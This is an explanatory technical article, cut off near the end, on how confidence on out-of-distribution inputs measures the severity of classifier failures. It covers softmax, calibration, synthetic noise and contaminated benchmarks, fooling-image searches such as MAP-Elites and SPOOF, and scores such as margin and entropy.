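# How confidence on out-of-distribution inputs measures the severity of classifier failures

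## Classifier probabilities and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. One that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, 0 to 9, and for every image it returns ten probabilities that add up to one. It does this even for random static, because it has no other form of answer. It could give each digit a probability of one tenth, but networks rarely do. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.69% of the test images. They then gave it images of pure noise. The top digit got an average probability of 91% when they drew the pixels from a bell curve and 83% when they drew them evenly from a range.

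A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. Many researchers measure confidence on out-of-distribution inputs such as static, often averaging it over a whole set (the mean maximum confidence), and treat a high value as a worse failure than a low one.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

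pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit for class *i* and K is the number of classes. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logits (−8, −9, −10) give the same three probabilities as (10, 9, 8), so a network that scores an image low on every class can end up with the same confidence as one that scores it high on every class. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, along with any information it might carry about an odd image.

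The gaps between logits also strongly affect the probabilities. Each additional point between two logits multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring class over the other by *e*. In a ten-class problem, a logit 4.5 points above nine tied rivals is enough for a probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the high confidence to softmax being a smoothed version of a function that gives one to the largest score and zero to the rest, which makes an even spread uncommon.

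Training sets the weights that produce the logits. It usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss (also called negative log likelihood), which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities match the true ones for the data. But training uses a finite set of examples, and a large network can label nearly all of them correctly. After that point, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. For example, raising the probability of a correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The loss has no term for static, so after ordinary training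 the network's output on static is whatever the weights happen to produce.

One more number can intervene between logits and softmax. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the exponentials. The logits (2, 1, 0) then give:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
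| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

As T grows, every probability approaches 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose T after training, using held-out labelled examples, to bring the probabilities closer to how often the predictions are correct.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

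An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. Most classifiers rely on the assumption that every input will be in-distribution, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. An out-of-distribution input violates it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. The two can vary independently. In the driving examples from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle might be an unknown category, while nightfall changes how known categories look.

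For judging confidence a finer division is useful, because the right answer differs from case to case.

An image of random noise is a nonsense input, one that a person would assign to none of the classes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such inputs "rubbish class" examples and wanted classifiers to give nearly uniform probabilities for them. They counted errors more leniently, treating a noise image as an error only if some class got a probability above 0.5. With ten classes, a classifier could therefore give one digit nearly five times the uniform probability of 0.1 without being counted as wrong.

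Other inputs show meaningful objects from classes that the classifier lacks, such as a selfie given to a food classifier or a photograph of a shirt given to a digit classifier. Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction for these inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) illustrates the danger with a chest X-ray classifier that receives a picture of a corgi. A high probability for tuberculosis could lead the system to return "tuberculosis" as its only candidate.

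Unknown objects are harder to detect when they lie close to the training data, but distant ones can also be missed. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which count as far from the training data. The network's uncertainty separated the digits from the clothing well overall, but it was very low for some items of clothing.

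An input can show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, such as a drawing of a dog given to a classifier that learned dogs from photographs. If the classifier correctly answers "dog", high confidence may be appropriate. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often make mistakes in such cases. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied too heavily on changes in appearance, so they could easily reject known classes in a new style.

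Researchers disagree about when a classifier should be uncertain. Valdenegro-Toro thinks uncertainty should rise whenever the data shift, and counts even dog breeds missing from the training data as out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues expect most image classifiers to handle a change of style, but make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse any input that departs from its training data. Their position seems the sensible one. Whether confidence on a drawing is a fault depends on whether the classifier got it right and on what its users need.

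The last group is inputs that someone has optimised to mislead the classifier. An adversarial example is an ordinary image changed slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixels of MNIST digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The good answer for these images is still the original digit. Optimisation that starts from noise can instead produce a fooling image, an unrecognisable picture that the network classifies with high confidence. The good answer for a fooling image is the same as for any other nonsense input.

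High confidence on such inputs is partly a result of the attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports tests on 14 models with an attack that adjusts an image in repeated small steps. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, the models were more confident on a randomly chosen clean image than on a randomly chosen attacked one only 37% of the time. At 8/255 the figure was 2.3%, so using confidence to measure familiarity would have ranked the attacked image as more familiar in nearly every pair.

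### The uniform ideal

No class is right for nonsense or unknown objects, so the usual ideal is the uniform distribution, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K (0.1 with ten classes, 0.001 with a thousand). *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) calls this "zero confidence" and adds a term to the training loss that pulls outputs on unfamiliar inputs towards it. Networks without such training can be far from this ideal. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave Gaussian noise to one network with 10 classes and another with 100, mean confidence was 77% for both, although the ideal was 10% for the first and 1% for the second.

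A uniform output is an ambiguous ideal because it can mean either "none of these" or "any of these", and softmax cannot distinguish the two. An even spread also may not always be best for an unknown object. If a classifier that knows only dogs, cats and lorries is given a picture of a wolf, leaning somewhat towards "dog" seems more sensible than putting a third of the probability on "lorry".

Other designs avoid part of this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class could give nearly zero for all of them, and that an older remedy adds an extra output for rubbish inputs. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, prefer an explicit "reject" class to training for uniform outputs. A uniform output is best seen as the least bad answer for a classifier that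 has no class for unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibration and two sorts of uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In the standard example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence: P(correct | confidence = p) = p. Deep networks often miss it even on ordinary test images. Calibration is defined for a particular source of inputs, so a classifier can be well calibrated on one source and badly calibrated on another. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which calibration error grew as the test images became more corrupted. When no class is right, a softmax classifier cannot be calibrated, because the share of correct answers is zero and the top probability among K classes is always at least 1/K.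 It comes closest by giving every class equal probability, and any confidence above 1/K is overconfidence. This is the simplest argument for treating higher confidence on static as worse.

A low top probability can have two different causes, which Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain with digits in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous because the two classes overlap. This is aleatoric uncertainty. A digit classifier should also be uncertain about a picture of clothing, because nothing in its training is relevant to clothes. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Softmax can learn aleatoric uncertainty from data, since ambiguous strokes appear in training with both labels, but it has no built-in way to register epistemic uncertainty. Ideally a classifier would report low confidence in both cases,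 but a user could not tell from the number alone which of the two had occurred.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful but less settled than textbooks suggest. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the common claim that more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty cannot hold in general. It constructs an uncertainty that no amount of further data from the same source removes, but that a single observation of another kind resolves. The digit classifier suggests why this matters, since a million more handwritten digits would give it no information about shirts. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple examples. Some measure disagreement among plausible models, while others measure how many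 models remain plausible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, changes category if someone knows the coin's exact physical state.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. In particular, they say it is misleading to claim that only epistemic uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the training data. They instead start from a decision and the losses attached to it, and derive the measure of uncertainty from those. People making different decisions may therefore need different measures for the same prediction.

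### Does a higher probability mark a worse failure?

High confidence may not be a failure when the input is a drawing of a dog. The calibration argument suggests that it is a failure when the input is static, but two facts complicate that argument.

A confidence of 91% can be low for a particular network. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a randomly chosen test digit had higher confidence than a randomly chosen image of Gaussian noise about 90% of the time, and 99% of the time for uniform noise. A user who knew the network's usual confidence on real digits could have caught much of the noise, even though its probabilities look close to certainty.

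Temperature also complicates the measure. If a classifier shown static gives one digit a logit 4.5 points above the other nine, which are tied, its confidence is 91%. Dividing every logit by two (a temperature of 2) lowers that confidence to about 51%, but the label for the static and for every other image stays the same. If nobody uses the probability, the failure is just as bad as before. If a system withholds answers below some confidence threshold (abstention), the drop might stop a wrong answer from getting through, provided that confidence on real digits has not fallen below the threshold too.

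## The inputs used to test classifiers

The digit network described above was more confident on Gaussian noise than on uniform noise, although only the distribution of the pixel values differed. Other ways of generating inputs change confidence much more, and someone who searches for images that fool the network can often push its confidence close to 100%.

### Noise, stripes and shuffled pixels

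Synthetic test images are easy to make, and anyone can reproduce them from short instructions. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives instructions for 17 kinds, with 400 images of each, for testing classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Uniform noise is made by drawing the red, green and blue values of every pixel independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise is made by drawing the values from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and clipping any outside that range. The width of the curve varies from image to image between 0.05 and 0.5, so the images range from nearly plain grey to harsh static. A third type of noise is made by setting each value to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

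In photographs, unlike in static, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and some colours are much more common than others. Shuffling the pixels of a real photograph keeps its colours but destroys their arrangement. Smoothed noise has random colours, but its neighbouring pixels are similar. Bitterwolf and colleagues make it by blurring uniform noise with a filter 10 to 85 pixels in size. This averages so many values that the result is almost flat grey, so they then stretch the brightness until the darkest value is 0 and the brightest is 1. They also include stripes and plain black, white and grey images, some of which a faulty or covered camera could produce.

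The pass rate is the percentage of synthetic images that a classifier scores above a confidence threshold, which is set so that 95% of real ImageNet photographs pass. For BiT-m, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small learned filters), the pass rate was 0% for black images, 48% for Gaussian noise, 81% for shuffled photographs and 93% for photographs that were shuffled and then blurred. For a version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it was 60.5% for images with horizontal stripes and 0% for plain grey images. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it was at most 4.2% for any kind of synthetic image. Testing with only black images would have revealed no problem in any of the three models.

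### Photographs from other datasets

A deployed classifier is more likely to receive photographs of unknown objects than random noise. Researchers usually test this case with images from a dataset that has different classes. Such a dataset is easy to find for a digit classifier, since pictures of clothing rarely contain handwritten digits, but much harder to find for an ImageNet classifier, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph.

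Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets that researchers had treated as out-of-distribution for ImageNet-1K. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. Six of the sets appear below, and the rates for the other six ranged from 20% to 53%.

| Test set | Contents | Images showing a known class |
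|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things from the iNaturalist site | 57.0% |
| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images from the larger ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that people had labelled as unfamiliar | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some contamination comes from overlapping class names. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped".

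High confidence on these images can be correct. One test photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A vision transformer labelled the picture "orange" with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and the benchmark counted this as an error. An older network, ResNet-50, labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted that as a success.

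Known objects in a test set distort average confidence in the same way. Suppose 60% of the images show known objects, and a classifier averages 0.90 confidence on those images and 0.40 on the rest. Its overall average of 0.70 looks alarming, but the relevant figure is 0.40. A better classifier that recognises more of the known objects would have a higher average and look worse. The distortion in real benchmarks was large. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the pass rate in some cases fell by more than half. On Species, over 85% of the images that the benchmark counted as wrongly accepted by one strong detection method actually contained a known object.

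Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Results vary widely between classes. With confidence as the score, one vision transformer accepted every photograph of a Galápagos fur seal, an animal close to the known class "sea lion", as a known class, but only 7% of the gramophones. Its average over all 64 classes was 52%, and a different choice of classes would have given a different average. They acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample of the inputs a classifier might receive, and they recommend publishing results for each class.

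Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, raise a different objection, that a detection method could be reacting to the style of NINCO's photographs rather than their content. Most of the photographs come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training images in both. In one of their examples, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but made two recent detection methods rate the picture as much less familiar. They therefore built a test set from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from. They removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the ImageNet hierarchy, and all living things, because the hierarchy classifies them inconsistently. They picked 637 of the remaining classes by hand, leaving out look-alikes such as violas, which people confuse with the ImageNet-1K class "violin".

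ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images. The manual work took 26 hours, or about three seconds an image, so some contamination probably remains. NINCO is the safer choice for judging whether high confidence on a particular image is a mistake, and ImageNet-OOD is better for separating new classes from new styles. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists both among the test sets for ImageNet, but it also calls ImageNet-O valuable, even though an audit had found 20% contamination in it.

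ImageNet-O consists of images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident, chosen to make the test difficult. High confidence on ImageNet-O is therefore partly a result of this selection, especially for networks similar to that ResNet-50.

### Evolving images that raise confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, built images from scratch that neural networks classified with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence. They targeted LeNet, a small network that misread 0.94% of MNIST test digits, and AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes and misclassified 42.6% of ImageNet test images.

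The MAP-Elites algorithm stores the image with the highest probability found so far for each class. At every step, it picks a stored image at random, alters it and runs the network on the result. If the altered image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The search needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two ways of representing an image. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, as one number in a grey digit image or three in a colour image. The numbers start as uniform noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in each generation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static.

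The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution alters this network instead of the pixels, so one change can affect the whole picture. The network is built from simple functions that produce regularities. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would also find recognisable objects.

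On MNIST, every run of the evolutionary algorithm with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings, though the images looked nothing like digits. The patterned images did contain fragments of the right shapes. Those classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar near the bottom.

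On ImageNet, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations of direct encoding, but 88.11% after 5,000 generations with patterns. Many of the patterned images contained a detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Some repeated the detail many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. The search did worse on dogs and cats, possibly because ImageNet has so many breeds. An image that raises the score of one spaniel breed may also raise the scores of others, and softmax would then divide the probability among them.

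The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 ImageNet test images as 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for images it classified correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. AlexNet was therefore about as confident on a typical patterned fooling image (88.11%) as on a photograph it had classified correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated each of the two ImageNet medians from 1,000 images, the best one the search had found for each class. A nonsense image counts as a failure if any class gets a high probability, so a low median doesn't rule out failures. The direct encoding had a median of 21.59%, but it still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

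A third method in the same paper uses the network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, computed how each pixel affected the probability of a chosen class, and adjusted all the pixels to raise that probability. Repeating this step raised the confidence to 99.99%, but the images were still mostly unrecognisable.

### Transfer and retraining

A fooling image might exploit a quirk of one network or a weakness that many share. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving patterned images on one network and showing them to another. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. For two networks trained on digits, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between networks of different designs, AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7%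 of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1%, so the networks clearly share some weaknesses. But labels transfer much more often than near-certainty does, and fooling images made on one network will usually understate how badly a search run directly on another could fool it.

Averaging several networks gave limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search against the mean output of three ImageNet networks. After 4,000 generations, it had found images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

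"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tests retraining. For MNIST, it adds 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class, trains a new network and searches for fooling images again. It repeats this until there are 15 networks, adding 1,000 new fooling images each time. The median confidence the search reached fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but was 99.15% for the fifteenth, although about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training images were fooling images.

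Retraining worked much better on ImageNet than on digits. Nguyen and colleagues added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and median confidence on fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network's error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The new network supported this by putting 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class, although it had never seen images like them. It seems to have learned how pattern-encoded images look, not how to recognise nonsense in general. The fooling images behind the 11.7% figure came from the same kind of search as the training examples.

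### Averages and worst cases

A test on random noise and a search for fooling images estimate different quantities. Write c(x) for the classifier's confidence on an input x. A researcher who draws inputs from a recipe q and averages the results estimates

average = E[c(x)], with x drawn from q.

A researcher who searches a set of allowed inputs S is looking for

worst case = max c(x), over all x in S.

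Average confidence on random noise images is easy to estimate accurately. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so with 400 images the standard error is at most 0.025 for any network. But a tester can learn almost nothing about rare inputs from the average. If one noise image in a million gets 99% confidence, a tester who draws 10,000 images has a 99% chance of missing all such images, and finding one would barely change the average. A classifier can therefore have low average confidence on noise and still be nearly certain about some noise images.

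The highest confidence that a search finds is only a lower limit on the worst case. If the search reaches 99%, the worst case is at least 99%. If it gets no higher than 20%, there may be no worse image, or the search may have been too short or badly suited to the problem. A high result doesn't show how common such images are.

Some tests combine random sampling with a search for the worst case. They draw a noise image at random, then adjust it in small steps to raise the confidence while keeping it within a fixed distance of the starting point. Averaging the results over many starting points gives an average of local worst cases. When the allowed distance is zero, this is the ordinary average, and as the distance grows, it approaches the worst case over all images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018)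 uses the same idea in training. According to Salehi and colleagues, its method lowers confidence both at each noise image and at the worst point in that image's neighbourhood.

### How search effort changes the result

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment, whose low median for directly encoded ImageNet images might have suggested that large networks are hard to fool with static. They first ran both searches on AlexNet with the original settings and got similar medians, 25.89% for direct encoding and 90.81% for patterns. They then gave each search more attempts and tried two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

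They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random and changes it to a random value. It keeps the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and the number of images each search tried per class.

| Network | Direct, 8,000 tries | Direct, 50,000 tries | Patterns, 2,000 tries | Patterns, 50,000 tries | SPOOF, 50,000 tries |
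|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

With about six times as many tries, AlexNet's confidence on the same kind of image rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. The ranking of the networks also changed: AlexNet looks the hardest to fool in the first column and the easiest in the second. ResNet-50 appears fairly resistant to both of the older searches, yet SPOOF reached 98.02% confidence on it after altering about 1% of the pixels. Each percentage depends on the test as well as the network, so to interpret it, a reader needs to know the starting image, the changes allowed, the number of tries, and whether the figure is a median over classes or the single best result.

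Results from Gupta and colleagues also seem to weaken the evidence that retraining helps. They fine-tuned the networks with fooling images as an extra class. Median confidence on patterned images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet, and it rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a new network instead of adjusting an existing one, which may account for some of the difference. Fine-tuning did help ResNet-50 against the long direct search, lowering the median from 79.51% to 2.60%. But SPOOF still reached 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50 when it had 150,000 tries.

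Newer image models have a similar weakness. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared to score how well they match. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started from a white image and kept the random pixel changes that raised its match with a caption such as "a photo of a [class name]". After 50,000 tries, the average match was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class, and the search had altered only 0.29% of the colour values. For 94.1% of the images, the intended caption scored higher than the 999 others. These scores measure similarity, so they can't be compared with class probabilities.

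For each image, the same experiment included a control with the same number of altered values but randomly chosen positions and colours. These controls matched the intended caption about as often as expected by chance, so a test on randomly speckled white images would have missed the problem.

### Choosing inputs by the output they produce

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, choose a target confidence first, for example 100% confidence in the digit 6, and then sample plausible inputs that produce it. The inputs come from a source of realistic images, such as a network trained to generate digits. The sampler moves through this source in random steps and favours images that are likely under the source and produce close to the target confidence. Nguyen's search doesn't favour plausible images, which is partly why it ends in static and abstract patterns.

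If the source contains only classes that the classifier never saw in training, every confident answer that the sampler finds is a mistake. In such tests, Booth and colleagues found images with an average confidence of 1.00 for the digit 6, and rendered scenes with an average of 0.96 for "one cylinder". These averages are high because the researchers targeted 100% confidence. The results show that confident mistakes exist among fairly realistic images, and the images may help explain the mistakes, but the averages don't measure how often such mistakes occur.

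Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, try to estimate that frequency. Their method, OmniInput, first estimates ρ(z), the relative number of possible inputs that give each output value z. People then rate a sample of inputs at each value, which gives r(z), the average share of them that are good examples of what the model is meant to recognise. The precision over all inputs that the model accepts is

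precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z),

where both sums run over the accepted output values. Suppose 1,000 inputs get confidence above 0.95 and 80% of them are good, while 9,000 get between 0.90 and 0.95 and only 10% of those are good. The precision above 0.90 is then (800 + 900) / 10,000, or 17%. The larger group dominates the result, even though the model does well at its highest confidence.

Liu and colleagues checked the method on a small model whose inputs were sequences of eight digits. They ran the model on all 100 million possible inputs, and the sampled estimates came very close to the full count. They then applied the method to language models. For an image classifier, even an accurate estimate could reveal very little about how the classifier handles photographs, because the method gives every possible input equal weight and almost every possible image is static.

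## Recording and summarising confidence

After choosing the inputs, the tester fixes everything else that could change the output: the network's weights, the scaling of the pixel values, the temperature and, for noise, the method of generating it and the random seed. The tester then runs the network on each input and saves the probabilities of all K classes. Next, the tester uses one formula to reduce each input's probabilities to a single score, usually the top probability, and another to summarise the scores of all the inputs.

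Saving only the top probability would rule out most later checks. The full probability vectors for 10,000 inputs and ten classes take up less than a megabyte. Saving the logits is even better, because softmax discards their overall level.

### Goodfellow's noise experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early set of such measurements in an appendix. They made 10,000 noise images the size of an MNIST digit by drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pixel values in real digits lie between 0 and 1, so about two thirds of the noise values could not occur in a real image. For each classifier, they reported the error rate (the share of images on which some class got a probability above 0.5) and the average confidence on the errors.

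| Classifier trained on digits | Error rate | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | undefined |

In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Independent sigmoids give each digit its own yes-or-no output. Softmax regression applies softmax to weighted sums of the pixels, with no layers in between. The radial basis function network responds strongly only near particular points in the space of images. It made no errors on the noise, so its average confidence on errors is undefined.

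Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same test on a convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. On 1,000 noise images, the network had an error rate of 93.4% and an average confidence of 84.4%. They concluded that a random input to a model built from linear parts is "overwhelmingly likely to be processed incorrectly". That describes the two softmax maxout networks fairly, but softmax regression's confidence was at or below 0.5 on about 40% of the images, and all the figures come from one kind of noise.

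The two reported numbers limit the average confidence over all the noise images. With softmax and ten classes, an image that isn't an error has a top probability between 0.1 and 0.5, so the overall average for the first network in the table must be between 91.4% and 92.1%. This is close to the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for a different digit network. For softmax regression the range is much wider, 46% to 62%, because 40% of its images have no reported confidence.

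The errors fell mostly into a few classes. The softmax maxout network classified 45.3% of its misclassified noise images as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were classified as frogs, and no noise image was classified as an aeroplane, car, horse, ship or truck. Confidence scores don't show this skew, which is another reason to save the whole vector.

Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixels of a noise image one step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded every time for trucks, even though plain noise had never been classified as a truck. The success rate was lowest for aeroplanes, at 24.7%, and averaged 75.3% over the ten classes. They also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without harming its accuracy on ordinary images, but noise shifted by one such step still fooled it.

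### Scores for a single input

Three other scores use more of the probability vector than the top probability does. In the formulas below, p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score | Formula | All probability on one of ten classes | Uniform over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p₍₁₎ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Margin | p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ | 1 | 0 |
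| Entropy | H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0 | 2.30 |
| Distance from uniform | ln K − H | 2.30 | 0 |

Yona, Feder and Laish (2022), in *Useful Confidence Measures*, compare two ten-class vectors to show what the top probability leaves out. Both have 0.9 on the first class. The first vector puts the remaining 0.1 on the second class, giving a margin of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.33. The second divides it evenly among the other nine classes, giving a margin of 0.89 and an entropy of 0.54. The second vector is therefore more confident by margin but less confident by entropy. Yona and colleagues lean towards treating the first as more confident, because the classifier has narrowed the choice to two definite options. For an image of static, both options are wrong, so neither ranking seems clearly right.

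Margin depends only on the two highest probabilities. With ten classes, a vector with 0.5 on each of two classes has a margin of zero, the same as a uniform vector, even though it gives the other eight classes zero probability.

Entropy uses every probability, but many unlikely classes can together dominate it. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes puts 0.9 on one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Its entropy is 1.02, which makes it appear less certain than a classifier that splits its probability evenly between two classes, whose entropy is 0.69. The highest possible entropy also grows with the number of classes, K, from 2.30 for ten to 6.91 for a thousand, so Yona and colleagues divide entropy by ln K to keep it between 0 and 1.

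The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the network's output from the uniform distribution. For a fixed number of classes it contains the same information as entropy. Swapping the two distributions gives a different measure:

reverse distance = −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ − ln K

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) uses the first part of this formula as a training loss and proves that it is lowest at the uniform distribution, where entropy is highest. For other distributions, the two distances can differ greatly. If nine of ten classes share the probability almost equally and the tenth gets 10⁻²⁰, the top probability and the ordinary distance are both 0.11, but the reverse distance is 4.28. A paper that reports a "distance from uniform" therefore needs to give the formula.

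In practice, the choice of score sometimes makes little difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried using the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the results were highly correlated with those from the top probability. The choice mattered more when Yona and colleagues tested language models that predict star ratings on reviews by people absent from the training data. After standard training, the calibration error was 10.71 when confidence was measured by the top probability and 2.70 when it was measured by entropy. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap. But those reviews had correct ratings, whereas static has no correct label, so the result doesn't show which score is best for static.

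### Summaries over many inputs

The most common summary is the mean maximum confidence. For n inputs with top probabilities c(xᵢ), it is

MMC = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)

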